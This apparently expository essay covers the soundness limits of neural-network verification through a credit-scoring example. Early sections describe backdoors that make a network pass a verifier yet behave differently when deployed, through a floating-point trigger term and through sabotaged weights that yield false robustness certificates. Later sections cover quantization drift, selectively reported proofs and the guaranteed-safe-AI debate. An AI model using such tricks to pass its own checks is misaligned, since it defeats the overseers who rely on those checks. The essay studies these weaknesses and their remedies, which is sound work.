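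Other researchers have hidden backdoors in networks this way. Zombori and colleagues built networks that a complete verifier certified as robust even though a trigger in the input changed their behaviour. Szász and colleagues (2025) used the computer as the trigger, so that a network behaves well on the verifier's machine and badly on the one that makes the decisions. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives a very short expression for detecting which arithmetic a machine uses, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. It equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent 2²⁴ + 1.

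A dishonest lender could add the term 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) to its credit model's logit. The term's exact value is 0, so for an applicant with a logit of 0, a 64-bit verifier would prove that the score is 0.50 and the loan is approved. The deployed 32-bit model would compute the term as 1 and output a score of 0.731, and the lender would refuse the loan.

Outward rounding alone doesn't solve this problem. Szász considers the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets the interval [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2], which contains only the exact sum. A machine that adds from left to right loses both ones and prints 2⁵³, which is outside the interval. The lender's software compares the printed number with the threshold, so a reviewer also needs a bound on how far the deployed run's result can be from the exact value.

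### The cost of sound arithmetic

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether these attacks also work against a more careful certifier, which applies the Lipschitz test described earlier. The certifier had been formally verified and uses exact fractions, so its own calculation contains no rounding error. However, it still assumes that the network computes with real numbers.

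For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only when the permitted changes were extremely small, between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. At the usual sizes, his search found none for the test images. He then sabotaged the MNIST model by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. In real arithmetic, the addition and subtraction almost cancel. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the detail in each unit's value.

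The sabotaged model still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray found false certificates for 24 of them. The same attack produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes) and 370 on CIFAR-10. The true counts could be higher, because the search could have missed some.

Rounding is therefore a minor worry in a 32-bit model that nobody has tampered with, but it matters much more when the party that benefits from a certificate also supplies the weights, as a lender usually would.

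Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. If m is the margin, L the Lipschitz constant, r the permitted distance and E a proved limit on the effect of rounding anywhere within that distance, the new condition is

m > L·r + E.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate he had found, and it certified nothing on the sabotaged models at the usual distances. The table shows the drawback on ordinary models. Each figure is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

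| Model | Rounding ignored | Worst-case E | E tightened with 64-bit measurements | GPUPoly in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 0.02% |

GPUPoly is part of ERAN, an older set of verification tools that also accounts for rounding. It adds an allowance for rounding error at every product in its analysis, and these allowances multiply through the layers. It performs this poorly even though Murray required it to cover a smaller set of changes. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop.

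With sound arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in 64-bit format, but neither certified anything in 16-bit format, which is closer to how large models run. Murray's method also covers only networks without smooth functions such as softmax, and it assumes standard IEEE rounding. He proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the Python program that produced these results is unverified.

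Few other tools account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the tools that assume real arithmetic in both the network and their own calculations. A verified checker can remove errors from the verifier's calculation, but the deployed network still rounds.

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested several tools on nine instances from the 2025 verification competition. They turned off the preliminary searches for counterexamples, which can hide a faulty proof by finding a counterexample first. α,β-CROWN reported two false properties as proved on a CPU and one on a GPU. PyRAT, a verifier that rounds outward only on CPUs, gave two wrong answers on a GPU. Its sound version made no mistakes but settled only one instance within five minutes, because switching rounding modes is slow.

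Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, although nine instances aren't enough to rule out ordinary bugs. Their own solver, JET, rounds outward, including on GPUs. It gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two instances, both by finding a violation. Because it proved no properties, the experiment gives little evidence about whether its proofs are sound.

Handling an unknown order of addition is harder still. In February 2026, Szász announced verifiers that can do this and catch the backdoors described above, but he was still preparing the work for publication.

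Developers can also design a network so that rounding never occurs. If a network uses only whole numbers and the absolute values in each sum total less than 2²⁴, 32-bit addition is exact in any order. *Spec2Weights* (2026) certifies small networks in exact arithmetic and carries the certificates over to the 32-bit versions. A language model writes these networks from a specification. One network with 9,481 parameters plays tic-tac-toe and provably never loses. Another validates completed Sudoku grids. These tasks have exact rules, so the method helps little with a credit model trained on messy records.

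### A different system after certification

A lender may verify one version of a model and deploy another. Suppose an applicant has a debt of 0.58 and an income of 0.3. The credit network from the first section gives this applicant a logit of 0.88 and a score enclosed by [0.706, 0.707]. The lender then quantizes the network by rounding its weights and constants to multiples of 0.25. The last constant changes from −0.2 to −0.25, which lowers the logit to 0.83 and the score to 0.696. The deployed model approves the loan, although the published enclosure supports a refusal.

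One remedy is to verify the quantized network itself. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, translate networks for integer-only processors into mixed-integer programs that reproduce their arithmetic bit by bit. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), bit-level verification can be done with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem if the floating-point format has a fixed exponent width. A verifier within that memory limit can still take exponential time. Whether the same limit holds for floating-point formats in general is an open question.

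Preprocessing can change while the weights stay the same. If an update makes the software replace a missing income with 0 instead of an average of 0.3, the score of an applicant with a debt of 0.6 and no recorded income rises from 0.731 to 0.870. An enclosure computed before the update would still pass any check against the old version of the software.

Hardware and software libraries cause subtler changes. For example, they can add numbers in different orders, which makes honest outsourced runs differ. Yao and colleagues point to FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a system adds numbers. It could help a reviewer test a lender's description.

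*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) observes that the usual file formats for exchanging networks hide number types and numerical optimizations. A verifier that reads only such a file therefore can't determine what the deployed program will compute. The paper also gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never falls as its input rises in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier that evaluates such a function only at the two ends of an interval, as interval bound propagation does, could miss a higher or lower output in between.

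Jia and Rinard suggest that every sound verifier should specify which implementations its results cover. The lender can add a hash of the deployed software to the certificate, and a reviewer can treat the certificate as expired when the software's hash changes.

Someone also has to look for changes after release. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) want approval of an AI system to depend on continued monitoring and on conditions for withdrawal that are set in advance. They cite a review of approved medical AI devices in the United States in which only 9.0% of the documents included a planned study of the device's performance after release.

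### Bounds over the wrong inputs

Most published certificates for image classifiers cover small changes to every pixel. Differences in lighting, angle and background between real photographs usually change pixels far more. A certificate can also show that a label is stable when the label is wrong.

Suppose a lender uses a deliberately bad classifier to check photographs of identity cards. It averages the brightness of the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and labels the card genuine if the average is at least 0.5. A criminal submits ten forged cards scanned under a bright lamp, and their average brightness is between 0.7 and 0.9.

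If each pixel can change by up to 2 steps out of 255, or about 0.0078, so can the average. For a forgery with an average of 0.8, the average stays within [0.792, 0.808], so no permitted change affects the classifier's answer. The lender can prove the same for the other nine. All ten certificates are sound and their bounds are tight, but the classifier accepts every forgery.

A genuine card photographed in a dim room might average 0.45, and the classifier would reject it. That drop from 0.8 is more than 40 times larger than the certified change. The lender would learn more by certifying a range of lighting. If dimming multiplies every pixel by a number between 0.5 and 1, a card that averages 0.8 could then average anywhere in [0.4, 0.8]. This interval includes the threshold, so the lighting test reveals the weakness that the pixel test missed.

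Stable mistakes also occur in practice. Murray's figures imply that the certifier that ignored rounding certified about 46% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but only 36% were both certified and correctly classified, so more than a fifth of the certificates were for wrong answers.

Ranges for lighting or rotation still cover only the changes that someone thought to include. For a credit model, a small box around an applicant's debt and income does not cover the loss of a job. The lender could widen the box to cover typical monthly changes in its records, but the bounds might then leave many more cases undecided.

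### True bounds that don't support the decision

The lender can enclose the first applicant's score in [0.731058, 0.731059], but such a narrow interval is no evidence that the score predicts repayment. The interval would be the same whether 730 or 300 out of 1,000 past borrowers with scores near 0.73 had defaulted. The score would be a good estimate of the risk in the first case but would greatly exaggerate it in the second.

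The threshold needs its own justification as well. Suppose p is an applicant's true probability of default, and a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 while a default costs it $4,000. The lender profits on average if

(1 − p)·1,000 > p·4,000,

which means p must be below 0.20. A threshold of 0.70 would make sense only if a repaid loan earned more than twice what a default cost. No amount of precision in the score would reveal that the lender had set its threshold badly.

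The enclosure also can't show whether a single threshold treats people fairly. If the model scores applicants with short credit histories too high, it will refuse many who would have repaid, even if the enclosure of each score is correct.

Jülich's distinction between computational and evidential bounds helps prevent this confusion. Konrad and colleagues similarly distinguish between types of checks. They regard formal checks as decisive only inside a specified formal system, and they say credit decisions also need institutional checks, such as a named responsible person and a way to appeal. Under their proposal, strength in one area can't make up for a missing requirement in another, so a lender with perfect enclosures but no appeals process would not get approval.

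### Favourable choices

A lender that chooses what to prove can mislead a reviewer without publishing anything false. In the earlier example, the records put the applicant's debt in [0.57, 0.63], which left the case undecided. If the lender instead starts from [0.59, 0.61], it gets an enclosure of [0.719, 0.743] and can claim to have proved the refusal. Both enclosures follow from their assumptions, but the records don't support the narrower debt range.

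The choice of arithmetic can mislead in the same way. For Murray's CIFAR-10 model, a developer could advertise a certified accuracy of 36% if the calculation ignored rounding, 17% if it allowed for 32-bit rounding, or 0% if it allowed for 16-bit rounding. The first two figures would guarantee nothing to a buyer running the model in 16-bit arithmetic.

If a lender attempts twenty proofs and publishes the four that succeeded but omits the sixteen that were undecided, readers will overestimate how much of the model's behaviour it has bounded. The four published bounds are still true if their proofs are sound. Selective reporting in statistics is different, because a researcher who tries twenty tests will probably find a "significant" result by chance.

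Registration in advance would limit this. Before running the verifier, the lender would give an outside body the property, input ranges, assumptions, number format and time limit, and promise to publish every result, including undecided ones. The reviewer could then see which planned proofs failed. The lender could still try the proofs in private first and register only those it knew would succeed, so registration has to come before the lender has the finished model or access to the test cases.

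An auditor could choose the cases instead. If the lender left out a group that makes up 5% of applicants, an auditor who draws 50 applicants at random has a 92% chance of including at least one member of that group. If the auditor chooses after the lender has committed to its model's weights, the lender also can't tune the model to those cases. But an auditor may know little about lending, or may depend on the lender for future work. An auditor could also make a good model look bad by picking impossible combinations of inputs.

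Konrad and colleagues favour several independent evaluators who work to criteria declared in advance and report their disagreements instead of averaging them. They would publish the scoring rules but keep sensitive tests secret. They don't report a trial of this proposal. A sensible division for credit would have a regulator fix a few properties that every lender must test, the lender propose others, and an auditor choose the applicants.

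### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think guarantees can cover a model's effects on the world as well as its output. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and others proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that world model. The result could be a quantitative bound, such as a probability of harm below one in a million.

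Critics mostly accept that such a proof could be valid, but doubt that the world model and the specification would be good enough. The arithmetic of probability supports this concern:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong).

If the proof bounds the first term at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the total bound is about 1%. Making the proof's bound a thousand times tighter would hardly change the total. The specification can fail too, because nobody has a complete mathematical definition of harm to people.

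Supporters have a partial answer. A world model can include many possibilities instead of a single prediction, and the bound can cover the worst of them. This makes the assumptions more credible but loosens the bound. Monitors can compare the model's predictions with events and shut the system down when the two diverge. Critics can also challenge specific assumptions in a written world model, whereas a test score leaves most assumptions unstated.

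The two sides also disagree about what needs to be verified. Critics point out that worst-case intervals for large language models are too wide to be useful. Some supporters reply that nobody needs to bound the large model itself. Instead, the model would have to produce a short program, control policy or small network, along with a proof that this output is safe. Critics respond that companies limited to deploying such outputs would lose to competitors that deployed large models directly.

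The steel-rolling programs described earlier come close to this arrangement and give each side some support. A language model wrote programs short enough to analyse, and a solver proved safety requirements for all 174 programs. But the best program could repeat the same ineffective action until time ran out, because none of the 11 requirements ruled that out. Once the researchers understood the fault, they could state the missing requirement in a sentence.

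Guarantees of this kind seem easiest to achieve for machines that engineers can test repeatedly and whose physics they already know well. They would be much harder for a lender, because its world model would have to predict borrowers' behavior over several years, including how being refused a loan affects their ability to repay other debts.
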